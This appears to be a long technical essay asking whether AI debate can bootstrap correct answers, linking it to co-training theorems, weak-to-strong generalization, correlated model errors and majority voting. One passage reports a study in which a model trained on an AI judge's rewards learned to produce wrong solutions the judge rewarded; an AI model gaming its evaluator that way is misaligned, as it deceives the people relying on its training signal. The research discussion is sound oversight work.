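# Can AI debate bootstrap correct answers? Co-training, independent views and shared errors

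## Co-training, AI debate and the question that joins them

Co-training is a machine-learning method for training a classifier when correct answers are available for only a handful of examples. Two programs, each working from a different source of information about the same examples, supply each other with training answers. AI debate refers to several procedures in which two or more language models answer the same question, respond to each other's answers and end with a single result. The two ideas appeared twenty years apart and for different purposes, but both use the output of one program to correct another on questions whose answers no person has supplied. Both also raise the question of how strongly agreement between two models that check each other indicates that their answer is correct.

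The question already comes up in office software. Model Council, a mode of the research assistant in Microsoft 365 Copilot, runs one query through GPT and Claude models at the same time and summarizes where their two reports agree and diverge. Microsoft says the user can then choose between the reports "with higher confidence". That confidence is justified only if the two models tend to go wrong on different questions. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity for three debating models, whose agreement could be three pieces of evidence or one decision that the others copied.

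### Learning from two views

A labelled example comes with its correct answer, usually because a person has looked at the example and written the answer down. An unlabelled example is the raw item alone. Labelling takes labour and raw items are often free, so a method that learns mostly from unlabelled data saves a great deal of work.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, proposed co-training as a way to sort web pages. They noticed that a page can be described by the words on it or by the words in links that point to it. Each is a view, meaning one of two or more separate sources of information about the same example. A video clip of a politician also has two views, the picture and the sound.

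Suppose the task is to find the home pages of university teachers. From a few labelled pages, a learner that uses only page text might learn that the phrase "research interests" is a weak sign of a teacher's page. A second learner, which uses only link text, might learn the same about "my advisor". If a link to an unlabelled page says "my advisor", the link learner marks the page as a probable teacher's page. This answer becomes a pseudo-label, which is a model's answer used in training as if it were known to be correct. The page learner then trains on the page's text and may find other typical words, perhaps a list of publications, that none of the labelled pages contained. It can then label pages whose links were uninformative, and the link learner trains on those. Blum and Mitchell called this an attempt to "bootstrap from these weak predictors".

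Blum and Mitchell tested co-training on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities, this time looking for the home pages of courses, which made up 22% of the collection. Training started from twelve labelled pages, three of them course pages. In each of thirty rounds, each classifier picked from a pool of 75 unlabelled pages the one it rated most confidently as a course page and the three it rated most confidently as something else. Those pages joined the training set with their pseudo-labels. On pages held back for testing, a classifier that combined both views had an error rate of 11.1% after training on only the twelve labelled pages and 5.0% after co-training. The page-text classifier's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link-text classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, possibly because links contain so few words. These figures are averages over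 five runs on a single collection, and Blum and Mitchell called for further experiments.

The method has a chance of working because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. When link text misleads, the wrong pseudo-labels tend to fall on pages whose own words have little in common, so the page learner finds no consistent false pattern in them. Theorems state exactly how independent the two views must be, but no theorem is needed to see the problem when the views of every example are identical. Blum and Mitchell observed that the unlabelled examples may then yield no useful information.

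### Two procedures with one name

In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of debate between language models and found no widely accepted definition of such debate. For the question of agreement, it matters most who decides the outcome.

In consensus debate, the models read each other's answers, revise their own and end with a vote or an agreement, with no outside judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that many later studies follow. Several instances of one model, usually three instances of ChatGPT in the experiments, first answer a question separately. Each instance then receives the others' answers and an instruction to update its own, and this step repeats. One example asks for the total number of gems in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds,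 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first instance made an algebra mistake and answered 225. The second found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, which gave the correct total of 595. The first instance then adopted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, both answered 595.

Here the exchange corrected a mistake through a calculation that anyone can check. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every instance began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one. But in other debates the models settled on a wrong answer, affirmed it confidently and cited their agreement with one another, so we can't tell from the final agreement alone whether an answer is right.

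In judged debate, two models argue against each other in a zero-sum contest, and a human or a weaker model decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

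They illustrated the proposal with a question about where to go on holiday. The first debater answers Alaska and the second Bali. The judge, who likes warm places, leans towards Bali. The first debater says the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess and that neither side expects to overturn. The judge never has to consider every possible destination, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever most damages the other's case. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they supported it with an analogy from complexity theory. They regarded the claim as something to test in each setting.

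Both procedures are common. The group settled the answer in 52.3% of the debate systems that Motger and colleagues catalogued, and a judge settled it in 39.1%. Their category of judge is broader than the one Irving and colleagues had in mind because it includes any designated model that reads the exchange and rules on it, whether or not the debaters were competing.

The simple alternative to both is a majority vote, which takes the most common of several answers given without communication. If three voters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the majority is right 80% of the time, no better than a single voter. A vote is also the natural baseline for consensus debate, because the answers debaters give before any exchange are already a set of votes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026),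 in *PACE*, points out that a vote over those answers uses only part of the debate's resources, so the later rounds are justified only if they improve on the vote.

### Three meanings of "bootstrap correct answers"

People who hope that debate can bootstrap correct answers may mean any of three things. The most modest is that debate gives the user a better answer to the current question, such as 595 instead of 225, without changing the models.

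The second is better labels for training. Co-training has this aim, and Du and colleagues also suggested that answers from debate could become training data for the same model, in a loop of self-improvement. A mistake does more harm here than at the time of asking, when it spoils only one answer. A wrong pseudo-label pushes the model towards repeating the mistake on other questions, and the altered model then produces the next round of labels.

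In the third meaning, a weak judge reaches the truth about a question it could not have answered alone. Irving and colleagues demonstrated this on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were picked at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players who saw the whole image each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. The judge then chose the true digit on 88.9% of the images, even though Irving and colleagues counted an image as a failure if any of the nine false digits could win. The players could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them, a protection that a judge of verbal arguments lacks.

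One experiment can combine the second and third meanings. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training on mathematics problems in which a language model acts as judge and assigns the rewards (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). When a single model trained directly on the judge's rewards, the rewards kept rising while its true accuracy rose briefly and then fell, which means it was learning to produce wrong solutions that the judge rewarded. With debate, accuracy rose to a higher level and stayed there. This closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy under direct judging and the best accuracy under training on the true answers.

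### Copies and shared errors

Most of this research uses copies of one model, which share the same weights and differ only in random sampling, prompt or assigned role. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, 81.5% of the debate systems used one underlying model for all participants. For judged debate, this is partly deliberate. Irving and colleagues recommended the same weights on both sides because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. Quanta Magazine reports that Irving likened the arrangement to self-play, in which a program gets better at chess or Go by playing against itself.

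Copies of a model are well-matched opponents because they are so alike, but this also makes it doubtful that they count as independent sources. Du and colleagues compared their method to writing a biography, where a fact gains credibility when several sources give it. That reasoning depends on the sources having different origins, whereas copies of a model all learned from the same training data. Random sampling varies how each copy works through a problem, so it can keep them from all making the same slip, such as the muddled algebra in the treasure chest example. But a false belief that the model absorbed in training is present in every copy. The result is a shared error, a question that two or more models or copies get wrong together, often with the same wrong answer. Further discussion is unlikely to correct it, because Du and colleagues found it very difficult to persuade any one instance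 to change its answer when many had given the same answer from the start.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the worry more formally. If every participant receives only the same prompt, their messages cannot add information about the answer beyond what the prompt contains. The messages can still help, because a model with limited computation may reason better when it works longer. But the benefit then comes from the extra work, and a single model might get it without debate.

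Using different models reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. They found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even across companies. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) attributes such overlap to similar training data, training procedures and architectures, and warns that a judge model is likely to repeat a mistake that the majority made through a shared bias. Kim and colleagues observed a form of this when a model they used to grade others accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

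The usual measure of the problem is error correlation, which is based on how much more often two answerers fail together than independent answerers with the same error rates would. It is 0 when one answerer's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails, and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. The 60% figure instead concerns whether two models give the same wrong answer when both fail. Error correlation can also be used to calculate an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as the correlated ones.

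Batra and colleagues used this measure to separate the dependence that copies start with from the dependence that debate adds. They ran three copies of a model for twelve rounds, either in debate or with each copy reconsidering its answer alone, and looked at questions on which the copies initially disagreed. The copies that worked alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10 independent votes, depending on the model, while the debating copies were worth 1.02 to 1.07, barely more than one. In shorter debates of three rounds, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more frequent than among copies that worked alone. The three models tested had only 8 to 10 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

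Measurements like these bear on all three meanings of bootstrapping, but they can't settle any of the three alone. Testing whether debate gives better answers at the time of asking requires experiments that compare it with a vote using the same amount of compute, because a comparison with a single answer would credit debate with gains that come from asking several times. The co-training theorems bear most directly on training labels, as do experiments that train models on the answers they agree on and then test them against known ones. For the weak judge, the relevant theory concerns whether an opponent can expose a falsehood, and the relevant experiments measure how often judges are right with and without a debate.

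## What the co-training theorems assume and what they guarantee

The course-page experiment showed that co-training can work on one collection of web pages. To find out when it should work in general, Blum and Mitchell first assumed that the two views of each example, x₁ and x₂, are both sufficient, meaning that either one alone determines the correct answer. One rule gives the answer from the page text, another gives it from the link text, and the two rules agree on every page that can occur.

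This assumption already makes unlabelled pages useful. If two pages have different text but identical link text, they must have the same correct answer. A third page whose text matches one of the two must share that answer as well. These chains join the unlabelled pages into clusters, and one label gives the answer for every page in a cluster. Blum and Mitchell analysed a case where each view has N possible values, half belonging to positive examples and half to negative ones, and all permitted combinations are equally likely. On the order of N log N unlabelled examples then join everything into two clusters, so two labels are enough. A learner that memorized a single view would need on the order of N labels. If the two views are identical, no such chains form, because each value of one view occurs with only one value of the other.

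Few real pages have identical text, so a useful learner has to generalize from the words in its training pages to new combinations. The main theorem covers such learners, and it requires more than sufficiency.

### The first guess as a noisy label

The extra assumption is conditional independence: once we know the correct answer, one view tells us nothing further about the other. Among course home pages, for example, those containing the word "handouts" must be no more likely than the rest to have a link that says "homework". In symbols, for any values that can occur together,

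Pr(x₁ | x₂) = Pr(x₁ | correct answer).

The theorem also requires a learning method for the second view that tolerates random label noise, meaning it still finds a nearly correct rule when some of its training labels have been flipped at random. For the first view, it requires a "weakly-useful predictor". This predictor must answer yes on a non-negligible share of examples, and those examples must be noticeably more likely to be positive than an example drawn at random. Blum and Mitchell proved that, under these assumptions, co-training can reach any desired accuracy from unlabelled examples alone. Labelled examples are needed only to find the weak predictor.

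The proof treats the weak predictor's answers as noisy labels for the other view. Suppose 22% of pages are course pages, and the predictor marks a page as a course page when a link to it contains a certain phrase. The phrase occurs in links to 10% of all pages, and half of those are course pages. Out of every 100 pages, the predictor therefore marks 5 of the 22 course pages and 5 of the 78 others. It is a poor classifier because it misses 77% of the course pages and half of its marks are wrong.

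For the page learner, though, these marks are good training data. Conditional independence implies that the 5 marked course pages are a random sample of all course pages with respect to their own words, and that the 5 wrongly marked pages are likewise a random sample of the other pages. About 23% of any group of course pages the learner examines will have a mark, compared with about 6% of any group of other pages. With enough pages, the learner can find the wording that separates pages marked at the 23% rate from pages marked at the 6% rate, and this same wording separates course pages from the rest. The blog post *The redundancy of view-redundancy for co-training* makes the same point by noting that the number of wrong labels in any region is proportional to the number of examples there, so the correct labels outweigh them.

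Blum and Mitchell wrote α for the share of positive examples that get the wrong label and β for the share of negative ones. Learning is possible whenever α + β is less than 1. In the example, α is 0.773 and β is 0.064, which gives 0.837. More generally, if p is the share of positive examples, c is how often the predictor answers yes and q is how often a yes is right, then

1 − α − β = c(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

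A weakly useful predictor has c above zero and q above p, so the right-hand side is always positive.

Standard results on noisy labels don't apply directly, because they assume that both kinds of error occur at the same rate, below one half. Blum and Mitchell have the learner deliberately flip some labels so that the two rates match. When the rates are unknown, the learner tries many amounts of flipping and compares the resulting rules on separate data. This comparison has to give equal weight to the group of examples marked positive and the group marked negative, because the rule that best fits the noisy labels may be wrong. For example, if α is 2/3 and β is 0, the useless rule "no page is a course page" contradicts half as many labels as the true rule does.

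The conclusion is so strong that it casts some doubt on the independence assumption. If every positive value of one view can occur with every positive value of the other, and likewise for negative values, the two views always agree under only four labellings: the correct one, its exact reverse, all positive and all negative. The unlabelled data therefore narrow the options to these four, and the weak predictor only has to select one. Blum and Mitchell at first found independence somewhat plausible for web pages, but they took this result as a reason to think it "perhaps not really so plausible after all".

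They also showed that sufficiency can be relaxed a good deal if the views remain independent. Suppose the best rules for the two views contradict each other on 10% of examples, 5% in each direction, and the other 90% divide equally between positive and negative. Passing labels from one view to the other then preserves 80% of the margin 1 − α − β, which is still enough for learning. Relaxing independence while keeping sufficiency doesn't work in the same way. *The redundancy of view-redundancy* points out that anyone can produce two sufficient views by duplicating a problem's full set of features. Co-training on the two copies is self-training, in which a classifier retrains on its own predictions, so its errors follow exactly the patterns it already uses.

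### When disagreement limits error

Blum and Mitchell's theorem concerns what is learnable in principle and provides no way to estimate the accuracy of two trained classifiers from the data at hand. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) supplied one in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, under the same independence assumption. Their bound uses how often the two classifiers disagree, which can be counted without knowing any correct answers.

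The reasoning comes from information theory. If the two views have nothing in common except the correct answer, then two classifiers that each read one view can only agree systematically by tracking that answer. Dasgupta and colleagues allowed any number of possible answers and let a classifier abstain. Take the examples to which the second classifier gives a particular answer and on which the first does not abstain, and let d be the share on which the first gives a different answer. With a very large unlabelled sample, the first classifier's error rate on the corresponding class is at most

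d / (1 − 2d),

provided that d is below one half for every possible answer. Disagreement of 5% thus limits the error to about 5.6%, and disagreement of 10% limits it to 12.5%. A smaller sample adds a correction, which grows with the number of bits needed to write the two rules down. Two classifiers that always give the same answer to everything don't qualify, because the bound requires evidence for each possible answer.

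The guarantee holds only up to a relabelling of the answers. A pair of classifiers might separate teachers' pages from other pages perfectly but swap the two labels, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal the swap. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore used unlabelled data to choose the classifiers and a smaller number of labelled examples to assign the labels correctly.

The case of yes-or-no questions is simple enough to derive in full. Let two predictors have error rates e₁ and e₂, the same whether the correct answer is yes or no, and let their errors be independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

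d = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂(1 − 2e₁).

If e₁ is below one half, the last term can't be negative, so d is at least e₁. Swapping the predictors shows that d is at least e₂ if e₂ is below one half. So when both predictors beat chance, neither one's error rate can exceed the rate at which they disagree.

A rearrangement shows why they must beat chance to begin with:

1 − 2d = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂).

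If both predictors are wrong 20% of the time, both brackets are 0.6 and d is 32%. If both are wrong 80% of the time, both brackets are −0.6 and d is still 32%, so we can't use disagreement to tell two good predictors from two equally bad ones. We can detect when one predictor is better than chance and the other worse, because d then exceeds one half. If either predictor guesses at random, d is exactly one half, however accurate the other is.

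These results change when errors are correlated. If both predictors have the same error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong rises from e² to e² + ρe(1 − e), and the probability that they disagree falls to 2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ). The following figures are for two predictors that are each wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions.

| Error correlation ρ | Disagree | Both right | Both wrong | Right when they agree |
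|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 64% | 4% | 94.1% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 72% | 12% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Each predictor's accuracy is the same in all three rows. As the correlation rises, the predictors agree more often, which looks like an improvement, but the answers they agree on are less likely to be correct.

An observer who assumed independence would underestimate the error rate by more as ρ rose. If the predictors have equal error rates and are better than chance, the formula for independent errors gives e from the disagreement rate, and 32% disagreement correctly yields 20%. In the second row, 16% disagreement would yield 8.8%, less than half the true rate, and in the third row the estimate would be zero. The rule that neither predictor is wrong more often than the two disagree also fails in the second row, and for predictors with 20% errors it fails whenever ρ exceeds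 0.375. A low rate of disagreement is therefore evidence of accuracy only if there is a separate reason to think that ρ is low. Counting disagreements can't show that ρ is low, because accurate predictors and strongly correlated ones both rarely disagree.

### Expansion in place of independence

Later theorems replaced conditional independence with weaker conditions. In *Co-Training and Expansion*, Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004) proved that co-training can succeed with strongly dependent views if the distribution of examples has a property called expansion. Roughly, whichever examples each learner is already confident about, there must be enough on which only one of them is confident, so that it can teach the other.

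In their model a learner either marks an example as positive with confidence or has no opinion. Let S₁ be the event that the first learner is confident about an example and S₂ the event that the second one is, with all probabilities taken over the positive examples. The distribution is ε-expanding, for some constant ε above zero, if for every choice of the two confident sets

Pr(exactly one of S₁, S₂) ≥ ε · min[Pr(S₁ and S₂), Pr(neither S₁ nor S₂)].

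Suppose both learners are confident on 20% of the positive examples, exactly one of them on 10%, and neither on the remaining 70%. The smaller of 20% and 70% is 20%, and 10% is half of that, so the condition holds for any ε up to 0.5. The proof implies that each accurate round of training multiplies the share on which both are confident by at least 1 + ε/2, as long as that share is smaller than the share on which neither is confident. With ε = 0.5, one round raises it from 20% to at least 25%. The number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/ε.

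The expansion assumption explains why practical co-training goes through many rounds. Under conditional independence, the examples that one view confidently labels positive, however few, are a random sample of the positive examples in the other view, so a sufficiently good learner could finish in one round. The same holds under weak dependence, an intermediate condition proposed by Steven Abney. Expansion also covers cases in which labels spread only gradually. Balcan and colleagues gave an example in which each view is a list of d numbers, and the second list copies the first except for one number redrawn at random. The views are almost identical, yet the distribution expands, with an ε on the order of 1/d. In another example, each view falls into clusters, and each cluster in one view occurs with only three clusters in the other. If the links between clusters form a well-connected network,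 a label for one cluster can spread to all the clusters of its class.

Completely identical views fail the condition for every positive ε, and the proof takes only a few lines. If x₁ and x₂ are always the same, let both learners be confident on the same set S, which contains some of the positive examples but not all. There is then no example on which exactly one of them is confident, so the left-hand side is zero. Both terms inside the minimum are above zero, because one is the probability of S and the other is the probability of everything outside it. No positive ε can make zero at least as large as ε times a positive number. What helps in the example of nearly identical lists is the single redrawn number, without which there would be no expansion at all. (Whether copies of a language model resemble the nearly identical lists or the identical ones is a matter for the next section.)

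Balcan and colleagues made weaker assumptions about the views but a stronger one about the learners, which must never be "confident but wrong". Blum and Mitchell's second learner could tolerate a large share of wrong labels because the errors were random. Without independence, errors may follow a pattern, so the proof assumes there are none. Some learners meet this requirement on suitable problems. For example, if the positive examples fill a rectangle, a learner can label as positive only the points inside the smallest rectangle that encloses the positive examples it has received. This rectangle never extends past the true one, so every point the learner labels positive is positive.

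Balcan and colleagues also used an approximate analysis and a simulation to examine what happens when the requirement fails. They built a network of positive and negative clusters, connected each cluster in one view to three in the other, and let a small fraction of the connections lead to the wrong class. Confidence started in a set of positive clusters and spread from there. Accuracy rose at first as correct labels multiplied, but the few errors that crossed into the negative clusters also multiplied, after a delay. Once nearly all the positive clusters were covered, only the errors could keep spreading, and accuracy fell. This happened when 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the connections were wrong. A lower rate only delayed the decline, so a practitioner would have to stop at the right time, which is hard to identify with few labels.

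### Two different learners on one view

Expansion may hold even when a problem has only a single view, because its definition can be restricted to the sets that the two learners can represent. Learners of different kinds may have few such sets in common, and then they won't be confident on exactly the same examples even when they read the same features.

Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, developed a theory for this situation. It requires two classifiers that initially disagree often enough relative to their error rates, rather than two views. One might be a decision tree and the other a support vector machine, two standard types that tend to make errors on different examples. In each round, each classifier labels some randomly chosen examples for the other.

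The analysis compares how much one classifier could teach the other with how much damage it could do. The disagreement d measures everything the teaching classifier could change in the other. Changes for the worse can amount to at most the teacher's error rate, so subtracting that rate from d gives an estimate of the useful information. Wang and Zhou's guarantee does not cover even the first round unless the initial disagreement exceeds both e₁ + e₂/2 and e₂ + e₁/2.

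For the two predictors with 20% errors, the threshold is 30%. With independent errors they disagree on 32% of questions, just above the threshold. At ρ = 0.5 they disagree on 16%, well below it. The highest correlation that still meets the threshold is about 0.06. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for improvement, so classifiers with more correlated errors may still help each other, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Wang and Zhou also proved that for any two error rates below one half, there are classifiers whose disagreement is as high as the sum of the rates, but a particular pair of learning algorithms may not find them.

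High disagreement is a good sign here because it is measured before training, when it means that the classifiers can learn from each other. The result from Dasgupta and colleagues concerns disagreement after training, when a low level shows that both classifiers are accurate if their errors are independent. But when two learners share a view and train on each other's labels, each learns to imitate the other, so they can come to agree without either becoming more accurate.

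This imitation is also why progress stops. Wang and Zhou proved that retraining one classifier on labels from the other can't, on average, increase its disagreement with the version of the other that supplied the labels. They also proved that the classifiers and the disagreement between them stabilize after enough rounds. As the two become more alike, they run out of useful information to give each other, the process becomes self-training, and further rounds may make both worse. Researchers in language processing had already observed such a decline. Even with conditionally independent views, Wang and Zhou's general guarantee ends early. For two classifiers that start with 10% error rates, it can hold until the rates have fallen to about 6%, whereas Blum and Mitchell's theorem, which relies on independence throughout, has no such limit.

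Wang and Zhou tested the theory on the collection of course pages and on three standard single-view data sets, averaging each experiment over 100 runs. Disagreement sometimes rose in the first few rounds, when the classifiers had so few examples that both were very simple, and then fell or levelled off. In the tic-tac-toe data, disagreement kept falling, and the error rates fell too.

### Views that carry the same information about the answer

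Sufficiency is a demanding assumption too, since many pages have link text from which nobody could tell the correct answer. Sridharan and Kakade, in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, dropped both perfect sufficiency and conditional independence. In their place they assumed that once we know one view, the other adds little information about the answer:

I(Y : X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε_info and I(Y : X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε_info.

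Here Y is the correct answer, and I(A : B | C) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A reduces our uncertainty about B once we know C. Conditional independence means I(X₁ : X₂ | Y) = 0. It limits what the views share apart from the answer, while Sridharan and Kakade's condition limits how much either view adds about the answer once we know the other. Their condition can therefore hold when both views are poor guides to the answer, as long as they are poor in the same way.

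The condition supports a different method from co-training. No classifier produces pseudo-labels for another. The algorithm looks at pairs of predictors, one for each view, uses the unlabelled data to discard pairs that disagree too often, and then uses labelled data to choose among the pairs that remain. If the predictors available for each view include the best possible one, the average loss of the chosen pair is at most

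the lowest possible loss + √ε_info + a term for the limited number of labels.

Because of the square root, the penalty can be large unless the views are close to equivalent. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε_info of 0.01 allows a penalty of 0.1. The unlabelled data help when they eliminate many pairs, because this shrinks the last term.

Identical views satisfy Sridharan and Kakade's condition perfectly, with ε_info equal to zero, because a second copy of a view adds nothing to the first. But every predictor agrees with itself, so if both sides use the same set of predictors, the unlabelled data rule none of them out. The bound still holds, but the unlabelled data no longer reduce the number of labels needed. The condition ensures that requiring agreement won't exclude all the good predictors. Whether it also excludes bad ones depends on how much the views differ.

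### A strong model trained on a weak model's labels

The most recent of these theorems concerns weak-to-strong training, which has only one set of features and no mutual teaching. A weak model or a crude rule labels the data, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The stronger model is often more accurate than its teacher, which is surprising because a sufficiently flexible student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

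Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explained this with a version of expansion. They replaced the assumption of two conditionally independent views with two other conditions. First, neighbouring examples, such as paraphrases of a text, must connect the correctly labelled examples with the wrongly labelled ones. Second, the student must be robust, meaning it usually gives neighbouring examples the same answer.

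Their experiment used film reviews and a teacher that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. Such a teacher would wrongly label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive but correctly label its paraphrase "a horrible waste of two hours" negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same label can't match the teacher on both, so if it copied the mistake it would also mislabel the paraphrase. If the teacher is right more often than wrong, and enough of the reviews it mislabels have paraphrases it labels correctly, the student does better by not copying the mistakes.

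The strength of these connections is a number c. Every large enough group of correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, and the share of wrong labels it reaches must be more than c times the group's own share of the correct ones. Let α now be the teacher's error rate within one class. For a fully robust student that fits the teacher's labels reasonably well, Lang and colleagues proved that

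student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2).

Without expansion, the last term would be α alone, and the bound could never fall below the teacher's error rate. When c exceeds 2/3, the term becomes negative. A second theorem covers examples that the teacher left unlabelled. Blum and Mitchell's setting is a special case of that theorem, with c = 1 and full robustness. The student is fully robust there because it reads only one view, so its answer stays the same when only the other view changes. Lang and colleagues extended both results to students that are robust only on average, but these versions require a stricter form of expansion.

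They then checked the conditions on the film reviews, which earlier work on expansion had mostly not done. The student was a simple classifier that used sentence representations from a pretrained language model. For negative reviews, the teacher was wrong on 11% of the examples it labelled. The measured c was 0.85, a tighter version of the bound limited the student's error to 5%, and the error was 4% in the worst of five training runs. For positive reviews, the teacher was wrong on 33%, c was only 0.50, the bound was 37%, and the student's worst error was 35%. The bound was therefore below the teacher's error for the class in which the student improved on its teacher, and above it for the class in which it didn't. This is one small experiment, and the values of c come from a heuristic search that could have missed less connected groups of examples, because finding the least connected group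 is computationally intractable.

The choice of student matters as much as the data. Lang and colleagues point out that a student model that only counts words could give "incredible" a large positive weight, "horrible" a large negative weight and every other word a weight of zero. It would match the teacher on every labelled review, including the mistakes, and learn nothing about the unlabelled ones. A classifier that trains on its own output can copy its own mistakes just as easily.

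*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) builds on this theory to identify which examples let a strong model outperform the weak model that labels its training data. It distinguishes easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can learn. When an example contains both, the weak model can use the easy pattern to label it, usually correctly, and the strong model can learn the hard pattern from those labels. Web pages with both a revealing link and a list of publications played the same role in co-training. The strong model can then handle examples that contain only the hard pattern, where the weak model's labels are unreliable. In a simulation from the paper, when very few examples contained both patterns, the strong model failed to learn the hard pattern and sometimes lost accuracy even on the easy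 one. As the number of these examples grew, its accuracy approached that of a model trained on correct labels.

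## Whether copies of one model count as separate views

To apply the co-training theorems to debate, we have to decide what a debater's view is. Copies of a model that receive the same question process the same text with the same weights, so by the standard of the web-page example they share one view. Their answers differ only because a language model samples each word from a probability distribution, so counting the copies as separate views relies on this randomness.

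A little randomness was enough in Balcan and colleagues' example of nearly identical lists, but only because the redrawn number linked each example to others. Sampling does not link different questions in this way. Two transcripts for the treasure chest problem may differ in every sentence, but neither could be mistaken for an answer to a question about French history. If both copies are confident about all transcripts for a certain set of questions and about no others, expansion fails, as it does for identical views. One copy can still correct another's slip on the same question, but the randomness does not help spread correct answers from questions the model understands to questions it misunderstands.

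### Independence given the question and independence given the answer

Copies of one model that don't communicate are independent in one sense. Once the question and the weights are fixed, knowing one copy's answer doesn't help predict another's. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, examined released logs of repeated sampling and found almost no dependence between samples for the same problem.

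This independence does not prevent shared errors. If a model's randomness is switched off, each copy's answer to a given question is a constant. Constants are independent of each other, so the copies' answers are independent given the question, even though the copies fail on exactly the same questions.

Co-training needs independence given only the correct answer, which is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 70% of them it is right 80% of the time. The other 30% contain something that misleads it, and there it is right only 20% of the time. Call this the 80/20 mix. A single sample is right on

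0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of questions.

If we consider only the questions whose correct answer is yes, and again 30% are misleading, a copy answers yes to 62% of them. If we learn that another copy answered yes, the figure rises to 74%, because the question is then probably not misleading. If the other copy answered no, the figure falls to 42%. If the copies were independent given the correct answer, the figure would stay at 62% in both cases.

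The distinction matters because voting and training both happen without information about which questions are misleading. When one copy's answers serve as pseudo-labels for another, the wrong labels are concentrated on the misleading questions, rather than spread evenly over each class as in the course-page example. On those questions, 80% of the labels are wrong. A learner flexible enough to distinguish them from the other questions will fit the majority of their labels and learn the wrong answers.

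Counting disagreements won't reveal the problem. Two copies disagree 32% of the time on questions of either sort, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 is the same whether 0.8 is the chance of being right or of being wrong. If their errors were independent, 32% disagreement would imply an error rate of 20%, but the true rate is 38%. The rule that neither predictor is wrong more often than the two disagree also fails, because 38% is more than 32%.

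### What a vote of many copies approaches

In the 80/20 mix, a vote among many copies is almost always right on the questions where each copy is right 80% of the time and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 70%. If the voters were independent given only the correct answer, and each still had 62% accuracy, the vote's accuracy would approach 100%.

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, states that as the number of votes on yes-or-no questions grows, the accuracy of the majority vote approaches the share of questions on which a single sample is right more than half the time. Questions on which it is right exactly half the time count as half. How far the model's accuracy on a question is from one half affects only how fast the vote approaches this limit.

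By this rule, voting can also make a model worse. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on 40% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A single sample is then right on 60% of questions, but a vote over many samples is right on only 40%, because it loses the correct answers that a single sample sometimes gets by chance on the harder questions.

| Number of votes | Independent voters at 62% | Copies, 80/20 mix | Copies, 90/40 mix |
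|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 60% |
| 5 | 72% | 68% | 59% |
| 101 | 99% | 70% | 41% |
| Limit | 100% | 70% | 40% |

With three or five votes, the copies in the 80/20 mix do nearly as well as independent voters, so someone running a small trial could wrongly conclude that the copies are close to independent.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the vote approaches the model's most common answer as the number of samples grows. A correct answer can then win with less than half of the samples if the wrong answers are scattered, or lose to a single popular mistake. Bay and Yearick distinguish the vote's accuracy from coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sample is right, which never falls as samples are added. In the 90/40 mix, at least one of ten copies is right on more than 99% of questions, but a vote among the ten is right on only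 56%, so the difficulty lies in recognizing the right answer.

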